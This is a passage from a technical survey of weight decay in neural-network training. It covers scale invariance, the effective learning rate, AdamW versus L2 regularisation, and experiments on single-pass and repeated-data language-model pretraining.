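Differentiating the scale-invariance identity $L(cw)=L(w)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\langle\nabla L(w),w\rangle=0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating it with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla L(cw)=\nabla L(w)/c$, so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

Without decay, a gradient step at right angles to the weights increases their squared norm from $\|w\|_2^2$ to $\|w\|_2^2+\eta^2\|\nabla L(w)\|_2^2$, by Pythagoras's theorem. As the norm grows, each step turns the weights through a smaller angle, both because the gradient is smaller and because the weight vector is longer. The effective learning rate is therefore $\eta/\|w\|_2^2$, which weight decay raises by keeping the norm down.

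Let $G$ be the typical gradient length for weights of norm 1. With decay, one step of plain stochastic gradient descent gives, on average,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|_2^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|_2^2+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w_t\|_2^2}.$$

The norm settles where the two effects balance. For small $\eta\lambda$, decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ per step, so at equilibrium $\|w\|_2^4=\eta G^2/(2\lambda)$. The length of a gradient step relative to the length of the weights is then

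$$\frac{\eta G}{\|w\|_2^2}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, each step turns the weights by about 1% of their length, or 0.6 degrees, regardless of the gradient size $G$. Doubling either $\eta$ or $\lambda$ raises this to 1.4%.

Van Laarhoven derived the equilibrium norm. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the relative step and extended the analysis to momentum and AdamW. Van Laarhoven's paper gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which would mean that more decay slows learning. This must be a slip, because the paper's formula for the norm leads to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Its CIFAR-10 experiments agree with the corrected formula, since the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

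### Copying the learning rate instead of the decay

If decay works through the effective learning rate, a network trained without decay should do just as well as one trained with it when their effective learning rates match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with batch normalisation in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018). For a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic gradient descent, weight decay raised test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. Without decay, the first layer's effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs.

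The first experiment applied decay to only some of the layers. Only the top layer had no normalisation, so it was the only layer where a penalty could constrain the function. Decay in that layer made almost no difference, and decay in the normalised layers accounted for most of the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a network without decay, but after each epoch rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to match their norm at the same point in the run with decay. This rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged and reproduces the effective learning rate of the run with decay. It recovered almost all of the improvement from decay, and adding decay to the top layer recovered the rest. Weight decay can therefore improve generalisation without restricting the functions a network can compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the higher effective learning rate increases the noise in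 training, which acts as a regulariser.

### Which transformer weights are not scale-invariant

In a standard transformer, hardly any weight matrix is scale-invariant by itself. A typical layer normalises its input, applies attention or a feed-forward network, and adds the result to the original input. The layer does not normalise this result before adding it, so nothing directly cancels the size of the weight matrices.

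| Weights | Effect of doubling them |
|---|---|
| Query or key matrix | Doubles the attention scores, so attention becomes more concentrated |
| Value, attention-output and feed-forward matrices | Increase their layer's contribution relative to the other layers |
| Input vectors of tokens | Increase the influence of the original token relative to what the layers add |
| Output matrix | Doubles every token's score, so predictions become more confident |
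| Gains in normalisation layers | Undo part of the normalisation |

Some transformers also normalise the queries and keys, which makes the query and key matrices scale-invariant. Other weights are scale-invariant only as a group. If the output matrix is separate from the input vectors, multiplying the input vectors and every matrix whose output is added to the running vector by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged, because each later normalisation cancels the factor. So even in an ordinary transformer, part of the total ℓ2 norm has no effect on the function.

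The equilibrium can still be a good approximation. Kosson and colleagues measured how fast the weights of a GPT-2 model changed direction during training, and the speed was often close to the prediction for scale-invariant weights. A gradient component along the weights acts like additional or negative weight decay.

### Why ℓ2 regularisation and weight decay differ under Adam

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by $\eta m/\sqrt v$. ℓ2 regularisation adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient, so Adam divides the penalty by $\sqrt v$ as well. AdamW applies the decay separately. Leaving out the averaging of the gradient $g$, the two updates for weight $j$ are

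$$w_j\leftarrow\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{v_j}}\right)w_j-\frac{\eta g_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_j\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_j-\frac{\eta g_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

Suppose that two weights have typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, and that the penalty is too small to affect Adam's $v$ much. With Adam, ℓ2 regularisation shrinks the second weight 100 times as fast as the first, while AdamW shrinks both at the same rate. This is why no single $\lambda$ makes the two methods agree, as Loshchilov and Hutter proved.

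For fixed $v$, the AdamW update equals an Adam step on the training loss with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\sum_j\sqrt{v_j}\,w_j^2$ added, as Zhang and colleagues explain for optimisers of this type. Like dropout's penalty, this one depends on the data, but only through the size of the gradients. The equivalence is approximate in practice because $v$ changes during training.

Implementations also define $\lambda$ differently. The common PyTorch version of AdamW removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of each weight per step, as here. The original version did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so its values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with PyTorch's.

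The equilibrium norm under AdamW is simpler than under plain gradient descent. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ gives every weight's update about the same typical size, so in a matrix with $C$ weights the updates add about $\eta^2C$ to the squared norm per step. Decay removes $2\eta\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, and the two balance at

$$\|w\|_2=\sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}.$$

A typical weight then has magnitude $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, or 0.039 for $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 39. These figures depend on the learning rate, the decay and the number of weights, but not on the text or what the network has learned from it. The derivation assumes that noise dominates the gradients, so real norms can differ.

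Raising $\lambda$ tenfold would still shrink the bounds for deep networks, because it divides each Frobenius norm at equilibrium by about 3.2 and the product over twelve matrices by about a million. If the matrices are scale-invariant, this reduction does not simplify the functions the network can compute.

With ℓ2 regularisation under Adam, the equilibrium depends on the gradients, so different layers turn at different speeds. Kosson and colleagues compared this method with AdamW for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The layers' speeds differed by a factor of up to about 30 with ℓ2 regularisation but were similar with AdamW, whose accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. Forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds roughly closed the accuracy gap.

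### AdamW's limit on the largest weight

Plain gradient descent with weight decay minimises the training loss plus an ℓ2 penalty. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, found that AdamW instead minimises the loss subject to a limit on the largest absolute weight.

The idea is easiest to see if every update has size exactly $\eta$ and depends only on the sign of the gradient. If $s_j$ is that sign, the update is

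$$w_j\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_j+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac{s_j}{\lambda}\right).$$

The new weight is an average of the old weight and either $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$. A weight that lies between these two values therefore stays between them. If its gradient always has the same sign, it moves towards one of them.

Adam's updates can be larger than $\eta$ on individual steps, so the full proof has to bound their average size. The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, that the learning rate never increases and its sum is unlimited, and that Adam averages squared gradients over at least as many steps as gradients. If AdamW then converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for

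$$\min_w\hat L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_j|w_j|\le\frac1\lambda.$$

At such a point, each weight either has a gradient of zero or is at the limit with the gradient pushing it outwards. If the training loss is convex, the point minimises the loss subject to that limit.

This differs from an ℓ2 penalty, which moves every nonzero weight away from the minimum of the training loss. Under AdamW, a weight inside the limit can end with zero gradient, because Adam can scale up even a vanishingly small gradient enough to balance the decay. For $\lambda=0.1$ the limit is 10, about 260 times the typical weight of 0.039 from the noise-dominated model. If no weight reaches 10, the solution is a stationary point of the unpenalised training loss.

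A limit on the largest weight also gives a weak generalisation bound. For a linear predictor with $d$ inputs of size at most 1, the weights that best match random signs are all $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$, so the Rademacher complexity over $n$ examples is at most $d/(\lambda\sqrt n)$. With 1,000 inputs, a million examples and $\lambda=0.1$, this upper limit is 10.

To test the theorem, Xie and Li trained a two-layer transformer for 12,800 steps, using the whole Penn Treebank at each step. With $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the largest weight stayed near or below the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 under three settings of Adam's averages. The largest weight exceeded these limits under the common setting that averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. Without decay, it kept growing.

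Xie and Li do not expect weights to reach the limit when gradients are very noisy. Noise enlarges $\sqrt v$ but mostly cancels in $m$, so the average update is much smaller than $\eta$. In ordinary pretraining, the limit may therefore have little effect on most weights.

### The averaging time

Weight decay also determines how long each update matters. Write $u_t=m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ for Adam's update direction at step $t$. With a constant learning rate, repeating the AdamW update $T$ times gives

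$$w_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^Tw_0+\sum_{t=1}^T\eta\lambda(1-\eta\lambda)^{T-t}\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right).$$

Apart from the initial weights $w_0$, this is a moving average of past updates, scaled by $-1/\lambda$. An update's contribution decays exponentially with its age, with a time constant of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Han and colleagues credit this view of AdamW to Wang and Aitchison (2024).

For $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the averaging time is about 33,000 steps. An update from 33,000 steps ago keeps 37% of its original size, and one from 100,000 steps ago keeps 5%. With two million tokens per batch, the averaging time covers about 67 billion tokens.

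A larger $\lambda$ removes the initial weights and the poor early updates sooner, but it averages over fewer batches, so more of their noise remains in the weights. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak lengthens the averaging time from 33,000 steps to 333,000. The best $\lambda$ should therefore depend on the length of the run and the learning-rate schedule.

The same product $\eta\lambda$ also determines how fast the norm approaches equilibrium. In the noise-dominated model, the difference between the squared norm and its equilibrium value falls to 37% of its initial size in about 17,000 steps. A much shorter run ends before the norm reaches equilibrium, and a small $\lambda$ hardly affects such a run.

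### Lower training loss and fewer divergences

The most direct experiments on single-pass training come from D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* They trained GPT-2 models on web text, mostly with 124 million weights, 50,000 steps and about 3.3 billion tokens. The final training loss was lower with a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a gain of about 0.02 nats. The generalisation gap stayed close to zero for every $\lambda$, including zero, and also in a model with 774 million weights, so the improvement in validation loss came from the lower training loss.

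Decay did not help throughout the run. For much of training, the loss was higher with decay, and it became lower only towards the end. D'Angelo and colleagues explain this with a bound for least-squares regression. After $t$ steps of stochastic gradient descent, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most about

$$(1-\eta\mu)^t\|w_0-w_*\|_2^2+\eta\sigma^2,$$

where $w_*$ is the best weight vector, $\mu$ the smallest curvature of the loss and $\sigma^2$ the gradient noise. A higher learning rate makes the first term shrink faster but raises the second. Decay keeps the effective learning rate high, so the model moves further from its starting point while noise holds up the loss. When the schedule lowers the learning rate at the end, the noise term falls and the progress becomes visible.

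They tested this explanation by copying the effective learning rate of the run with decay, as Zhang and colleagues had done for image classifiers. Under Adam this rate is roughly $\eta/\|w\|_2$, because Adam's updates do not grow with the gradients. They trained a model without decay, using a learning-rate schedule that matched this ratio, and its loss curve followed that of the run with decay throughout training. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty gave the same benefit as decoupled decay in this experiment.

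Matching the learning rate worked only in 32-bit precision. Developers usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. The matched runs diverged midway in this format. In separate bfloat16 experiments with longer sequences and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged late in training and did not recover. Weight decay and 32-bit precision each prevented this. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 did too, but left a higher final loss.

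Kosson and colleagues obtained the benefits of decay without shrinking the weights. Their modified AdamW keeps each unit's weight vector at its initial length and rotates it at each step by the amount predicted for equilibrium. An optional adjustable gain can still change the unit's scale. The table gives the losses in nats for GPT-2 with 124 million weights on web text.

| Method | Shorter run | Longer run |
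|---|---|---|
| AdamW without decay | 3.21 | Unstable |
| AdamW with decay | 3.18 | 2.94 |
| Fixed norms and controlled turning | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Training with weight decay and training with fixed weight norms give losses that differ by no more than the variation between random seeds. How fast the weights change direction therefore seems to matter more than their final size.

### Matching the decay to the length of the run

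A larger $\lambda$ works better in shorter runs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained a transformer with 124 million weights on between 1 billion and 16.8 billion tokens from a 100-billion-token dataset. With AdamW and a fixed learning rate, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gave a lower validation loss than 0.1 for every training length except the longest. Training without weight decay was clearly worse than using 0.1, and for most optimisers the gap grew with longer training. A larger $\lambda$ also kept the ℓ2 norm of the weights smaller, but in the longest run the model with the smallest norm was not the best.

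Han and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They varied $\lambda$ in Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models and measured the validation loss after one epoch. The table also shows the averaging time at the best $\lambda$, calculated from the peak learning rate, and the $\lambda$ that performed best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

| Model size and training tokens | Steps | Best $\lambda$ for validation loss | Averaging time in steps | Share of run | Best $\lambda$ after fine-tuning |
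|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights, 10 billion tokens | 9,500 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 84% | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 19,100 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion weights, 80 billion tokens | 38,100 | 1.0 | 6,700 | 17% | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion weights, 30 billion tokens | 14,300 | 0.6 | 4,200 | 29% | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion weights, 210 billion tokens | 100,100 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 25% | 0.3 |

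The two OLMo-2 rows are the most informative because they have the same peak learning rate and batch size, but the longer run has seven times as many steps. Keeping the averaging time at the same share of the run would mean dividing the shorter run's $\lambda$ of 0.6 by seven. That gives 0.086, close to the longer run's best tested value of 0.1. The agreement may be partly luck, since the longer run tested only four values of $\lambda$ and used a different learning-rate schedule.

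According to Han and colleagues, *Power Lines* (Bergsma et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from scaling laws. It recommends reducing $\lambda$ as training tokens per weight increase, to get the lowest pretraining loss. The averaging time gives a reason for this rule, but a norm bound gives no obvious one.

### Worse pretraining loss, better fine-tuning

The $\lambda$ that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best model after fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for particular tasks, and Han and colleagues call how well it learns from this further training its plasticity. In four of their five groups of models, the best $\lambda$ for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was larger than the best $\lambda$ for validation loss, and in the fifth group the two were the same.

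The conflict between validation loss and performance after fine-tuning is clearest in OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens. Weight decay of $\lambda=0.1$, 0.3 and 1.0 gave validation losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats, or perplexities of 13.6, 13.7 and 15.0. Yet after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, the models with $\lambda=0.3$ and 1.0 did noticeably better than the one with 0.1, and 0.3 was the best of the values tested. Before fine-tuning, the model with $\lambda=1.0$ also did worse on five language and common-sense benchmarks, averaging 56% accuracy compared with 61% for $\lambda=0.1$.

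This comparison includes few models, and the one with $\lambda=0.1$ came from an earlier project. But larger coefficients also helped fine-tuned models in the other groups and in tests with different learning rates and batch sizes. The experiments cover only models with up to 4 billion weights and only supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to much larger models or to reinforcement learning.

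One possible explanation is that decay lowers the rank of the attention matrices. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices. An ℓ2 penalty on both matrices in effect penalises the sum of the product's singular values (see the section on deep networks), which favours a low rank. Han and colleagues credit this argument to Kobayashi and colleagues (2024). In the OLMo-2 models, a $\lambda$ of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the query–key product, while the default of 0.1 left it nearly full. The rank of the value–output product changed much less. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product collapsed when $\lambda$ was above 1.0, and performance dropped sharply.

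Stronger decay also made a text's sentiment and topic easier to predict from the model's activations with a linear classifier. Han and colleagues stress that these findings are correlations, so they don't show that lower rank or clearer representations cause the better fine-tuning results.

### The small gap that remains

Even a single pass can leave a small generalisation gap, because the finished model has trained on its training text and not on the validation text. Han and colleagues measured this gap in OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, and it shrank steadily as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1.0. The validation loss was lowest at $\lambda = 0.6$, above which the training loss rose by more than the gap shrank.

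A norm bound would lead one to expect the shrinking gap, but the averaging time could also explain it. Stronger decay removes the effects of old updates faster, including whatever the model memorised from particular texts. Raising $\lambda$ both reduces the norm and shortens the averaging time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A better test would change the norms while keeping the effective learning rate and the averaging time fixed.

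Weight decay lowered the training loss in the GPT-2 experiments. A penalty cannot lower the minimum of the training loss, so decay must have helped the optimiser get closer to a good solution in the steps available. This result is not evidence for norm bounds, because they limit the gap between training and test loss, which was close to zero with or without decay.

These results don't refute the bounds either, because single-pass training is a poor test of whether smaller norms reduce overfitting. That question matters more when a model trains on the same text many times.

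## Repeated data: where strong weight decay does reduce overfitting

A transformer that makes many passes over the same text during training overfits, and a weight decay much stronger than the usual 0.1 helps. The best coefficients in experiments from 2025 and 2026 were often between 0.3 and 3.2. ℓ2-type regularisation can therefore work for language models, although dropout did better in the two studies that tried both methods in the same models.

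### Tuning the decay for 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when text is fixed but computing power is not. They expect this to become common, because computing power for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by only about 3%. They used AdamW to train Llama-style transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on the same 200 million tokens.

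They first kept the standard recipe and tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. A tenfold increase in size then lowered the validation loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million. Next they tuned the weight decay as well, until changing any single setting no longer improved the model.

| Weights | Best weight decay $\lambda$ | Best number of epochs | Best learning rate |
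|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings, the loss fell with each increase in model size. It closely followed the curve $0.05/N^{1.02}+3.43$, where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The curve drops from about 3.8 nats for the smallest model to about 3.5 for the largest, which has seven weights for every token of text. The limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is an extrapolation from four sizes, but repeating the runs with other random seeds changed it by at most 0.02.

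Averaging the scores of several separately trained models reduced the loss more than strong weight decay alone. An average of three models with 300 million weights each beat the loss of 3.43 that the curve gives for a single model of unlimited size. With the settings that were best for a single model, the extrapolated limit for a very large ensemble was 3.34. When Kim and colleagues chose the settings for large ensembles instead, the best members trained for more epochs with less weight decay, and the limit fell to 3.27. Each member then overfits more, but averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between members. The best amount of weight decay therefore depends on what else is reducing overfitting.

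Running an ensemble of eight models takes a lot of compute. A single model with 300 million weights, trained to imitate the ensemble, kept 83% of its improvement over the best regularised model of that size and also reached a loss below 3.43.

### An overfitting term in the scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) extended the usual law to repeated text. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs.

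They fitted the usual law to the runs with one epoch and used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The observed losses were higher than predicted. Their simplest formula for the excess adds a single constant, $P$:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^\beta}+P\,R\,\frac NU.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of extra epochs after the first. $E$ is the loss that no model can get below, the second term is the loss added by a small model, and the third is the loss added by too little training. Extra epochs lower the third term exactly as new text would, but they raise the last term, which is zero for a single epoch and grows with each extra epoch and with the number of weights per unique token.

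A model with 250 million weights that trains for 16 epochs on 100 million tokens has $R=15$ and $N/U=2.5$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the fitted $P$ is 0.023, so the overfitting term is $0.023\times15\times2.5$, or 0.86 nats. This term compares the validation loss with the loss expected from training on fresh text, so it differs from the generalisation gap.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law separately for four strengths of weight decay. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut $P$ by a factor of 29. The last three columns apply their fitted constants to the example.

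| $\lambda$ | $P$ | Floor $E$ | Loss with 1.6 billion fresh tokens | Overfitting term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 | 3.07 | 0.86 | 3.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 | 3.08 | 0.48 | 3.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 | 3.16 | 0.27 | 3.42 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 | 3.63 | 0.03 | 3.66 |

At $\lambda=3.0$ the overfitting has almost vanished, but the model fits so much worse that the total loss is higher than at 1.0. The harm from strong decay is clearest when text is plentiful. For the same model and 6 billion fresh tokens, the fitted loss is 2.82 at $\lambda=0.1$, 2.97 at 1.0 and 3.56 at 3.0.

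The best $\lambda$ therefore rises as text gets scarcer and computing power more plentiful. The next table gives the training budget, in arithmetic operations, above which each $\lambda$ does better than the one before it. These budgets come from a four-constant version of the law and assume the best model size and number of epochs for each $\lambda$. For scale, one epoch of the example model takes about $1.5\times10^{17}$ operations.

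| Change in $\lambda$ | 100 million unique tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | $3.5\times10^{17}$ | $9.0\times10^{17}$ | $2.7\times10^{18}$ |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | $3.8\times10^{18}$ | $1.4\times10^{19}$ |
| 1.0 to 3.0 | $3.0\times10^{18}$ | $1.6\times10^{19}$ | Not within the range studied |

They tested these predictions by training the models that the law recommends for each strength.

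| Unique tokens | Operations | $\lambda=0.1$ | Perplexity | $\lambda=1.0$ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $3\times10^{18}$ | 350M weights, 6 epochs | 23.38 | 350M weights, 6 epochs | 22.93 |
| 250 million | $5\times10^{18}$ | 700M weights, 5 epochs | 22.91 | 550M weights, 6 epochs | 21.66 |
| 250 million | $10^{19}$ | 3B weights, 2 epochs | 23.13 | 1B weights, 6 epochs | 20.34 |
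| 500 million | $10^{19}$ | 700M weights, 5 epochs | 18.52 | 830M weights, 4 epochs | 18.75 |
| 500 million | $3\times10^{19}$ | 5B weights, 2 epochs | 18.16 | 2.5B weights, 4 epochs | 16.63 |

With 250 million tokens, tripling the budget lowered perplexity from 22.93 to 20.34 under strong decay but hardly improved it under the usual decay. In the two rows near the predicted crossover (the first and the fourth), the two decay strengths give similar results, as expected.

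$P$ depends on more than weight decay. Switching to a corpus of filtered educational text changed it by only 5%, but the fitted $P$ was 0.0029, an eighth of the value above, on runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023, which used a different architecture and tokeniser. The learning rate was the same for every $\lambda$, so tuning it might remove some of the harm from strong decay.

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a law in which repeated tokens become less and less useful but never harmful. In the experiments of Lovelace and colleagues, this law explains 58% of the variation among multi-epoch runs at $\lambda=0.1$, and adding the one-constant overfitting term raises this to 95%. Raising weight decay to $\lambda=1.0$ lets the older law explain 95% without that term.

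This may reconcile two approaches that seem to conflict. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also use a law without an overfitting term. In their law, each repeated token counts as some fraction of a fresh one, and the total value of repetition levels off, sooner for larger models. But they used validation loss to choose the weight decay from values between 0.1 and 1.6, so their runs had less overfitting for the law to account for than runs with weight decay fixed at 0.1.

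### 96 billion tokens once, or 1 billion tokens 96 times

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between fresh and repeated text. They trained models with a billion weights, with and without weight decay, on a total of 96 billion tokens, which were either all new or 96 passes over the same billion tokens.

An ordinary next-token model trained on fresh text gained nothing from weight decay and converged faster without it, although D'Angelo and colleagues had found a small gain in their single-pass GPT-2 runs. When the text was repeated, removing weight decay made the same kind of model much worse on both validation loss and benchmarks. The architecture and the number of tokens processed were the same, so the difference comes from the repetition.

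Ni and colleagues ran the same comparison on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens throughout a text. These models trained well for 96 epochs even without weight decay, though decay still improved their final results slightly. A different random set of tokens is hidden in each epoch, so the model rarely gets exactly the same example twice, which is probably why it depends less on weight decay.

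### Dropout and weight decay in the same transformers

Two studies tested both methods in the same models and got conflicting results for weight decay. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a transformer with 0.6 billion weights for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.1, the validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. LAMBADA, one of the six benchmarks, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

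| Training method | Average of six benchmarks | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | 46.83 | 44.05 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 | 50.82 |
| Dropout 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 | 56.63 |

Stronger decay achieved 70% of the improvement from dropout, compared with 10% to 17% for a tuned ℓ2 penalty in the LSTMs of Wei and colleagues. Most of the remaining difference between decay and dropout comes from LAMBADA. On the other five benchmarks, decay achieved 84% of dropout's improvement. The comparison may understate what decay can do, because results were still improving at 0.5, the strongest value tested.

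The effect of dropout also depended on which layers used it. In the attention layers, a rate of 0.1 stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved benchmark scores. In the feed-forward layers, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 worked well, but 0.5 was too high.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found almost no effect of weight decay. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how often the text repeated, in ordinary transformers and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. Weight decays of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 gave results that differed by no more than the noise. Dropout made performance worse when there was little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage when there was a lot. Randomly switching off the whole output of a feed-forward layer had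 a similar benefit and did less harm at low repetition.

The strongest decay in that sweep is an eighth of the largest value that Kim and colleagues selected. Jha and colleagues note that the small differences were in a consistent order, so a wider sweep might have revealed an effect. Their results leave open whether a decay of 1 or 3 would work, but they show that tuning over an ordinary range can make weight decay look useless in models that dropout helps a lot.

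The mixture-of-experts models also overfitted sooner than ordinary transformers that use as many weights per token. The damage from overfitting tracked the total number of weights, including those in experts that a given token does not use. This agrees with the $N/U$ in the overfitting term, if $N$ counts all the weights.

### How much decay an epoch applies

The best $\lambda$ also depends on the batch size, which earlier repeated-data studies had kept fixed. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) tuned the batch size together with the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of epochs, for a billion unique tokens. A model with 1.5 billion weights did best with batches of 64 sequences, reaching a validation loss of 2.977 after 20 epochs, compared with 3.124 after 8 epochs for batches of 512.

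At a batch size of 64, the best $\lambda$ for the first epoch was 0.3, and it remained best until the loss stopped improving. For models with 153 million and 474 million weights, the best value at this batch size was the usual 0.1, although the search allowed values up to 3.0. Tuning the decay mattered more with large batches and less training text. Min suggests that the noisier gradients of small batches already act as a regulariser.

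Another, simpler reason is that AdamW applies decay once per step, so cutting the batch size to an eighth gives eight times as many decay steps per epoch. The table shows how much of a weight one epoch of decay removes if the weight gets no gradient from the training loss. The figures use the peak learning rate, so they are too high for runs in which the learning rate falls steadily. The first row is for the default penalty in the LSTM experiments.

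| Training run | $\lambda$ | Steps per epoch | Removed per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM on the Penn Treebank | 0.0000012 | 630 | 2.3% |
| 0.6B transformer, 3 billion tokens | 0.1 | 357 | 1.1% |
| 0.6B transformer, 3 billion tokens | 0.5 | 357 | 5.2% |
| Scaling-law runs, 100 million tokens | 0.1 | 1,526 | 3.0% |
| Scaling-law runs, 100 million tokens | 1.0 | 1,526 | 26% |
| 1.5B transformer, batches of 512 | 0.3 | 477 | 25% |
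| 1.5B transformer, batches of 64 | 0.3 | 3,815 | 68% |

By this measure, in two of these set-ups the standard weight decay of 0.1 was as weak as the LSTM default. The best small-batch run had a lower $\lambda$ than the best scaling-law runs on scarce text but removed far more of each weight per epoch, so comparing $\lambda$ between papers can be misleading.

The order of the training sequences and the way documents are cut into them also affect how much decay a model needs. Kim and colleagues used the same sequences in the same order in every epoch. For the 1.5-billion-weight model with batches of 512, Min found a loss of 3.205 with this fixed order, 3.124 after reshuffling the sequences each epoch, and 3.064 after also cutting the documents into new sequences. The last run used a $\lambda$ of 1.0 and improved for 24 epochs instead of 8. Some of the overfitting in a fixed-order run may come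 from the fixed order.

Applying weight decay to the tokens' input vectors also helped. With batches of 64, it lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.951, and to 2.946 when the model also used the same vectors to score output tokens. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's small Wikipedia models, however, exempting these vectors from decay had lowered the loss. The set-ups differed, but both results would fit the general pattern if repetition makes the vectors overfit.

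### Why the LSTM results look different

The benefit of strong decay in transformers may be closer to the LSTM result than it first appears. Wei and colleagues' best ℓ2 penalty lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.09 nats. In the five trained comparisons of Lovelace and colleagues, strong decay changed the loss by between +0.01 and −0.13 nats relative to the usual decay. Both baselines were fair, since one was judged by its best validation result and the other used a recommended model size and number of epochs. The much larger gain of about 0.5 nats predicted in the 16-epoch example comes from comparing strong decay with a model trained for far too long.

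The LSTM penalty looked like a failure mainly in comparison with dropout, which lowered the loss by about 0.5 nats. Kim and colleagues, Lovelace and colleagues, and Min did not use dropout in their main experiments, so we cannot tell from those experiments whether the benefit of strong weight decay would look equally modest compared with that of dropout.

Still, decay might really work better in these transformers for several reasons. Experiments have tested two of them, but only by comparing transformers with one another.

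The strength of the weight decay is the best-supported explanation. A decay of 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting, but raising it to 0.5 or 1.0 greatly reduced it. We don't know whether the LSTMs would have responded in the same way.

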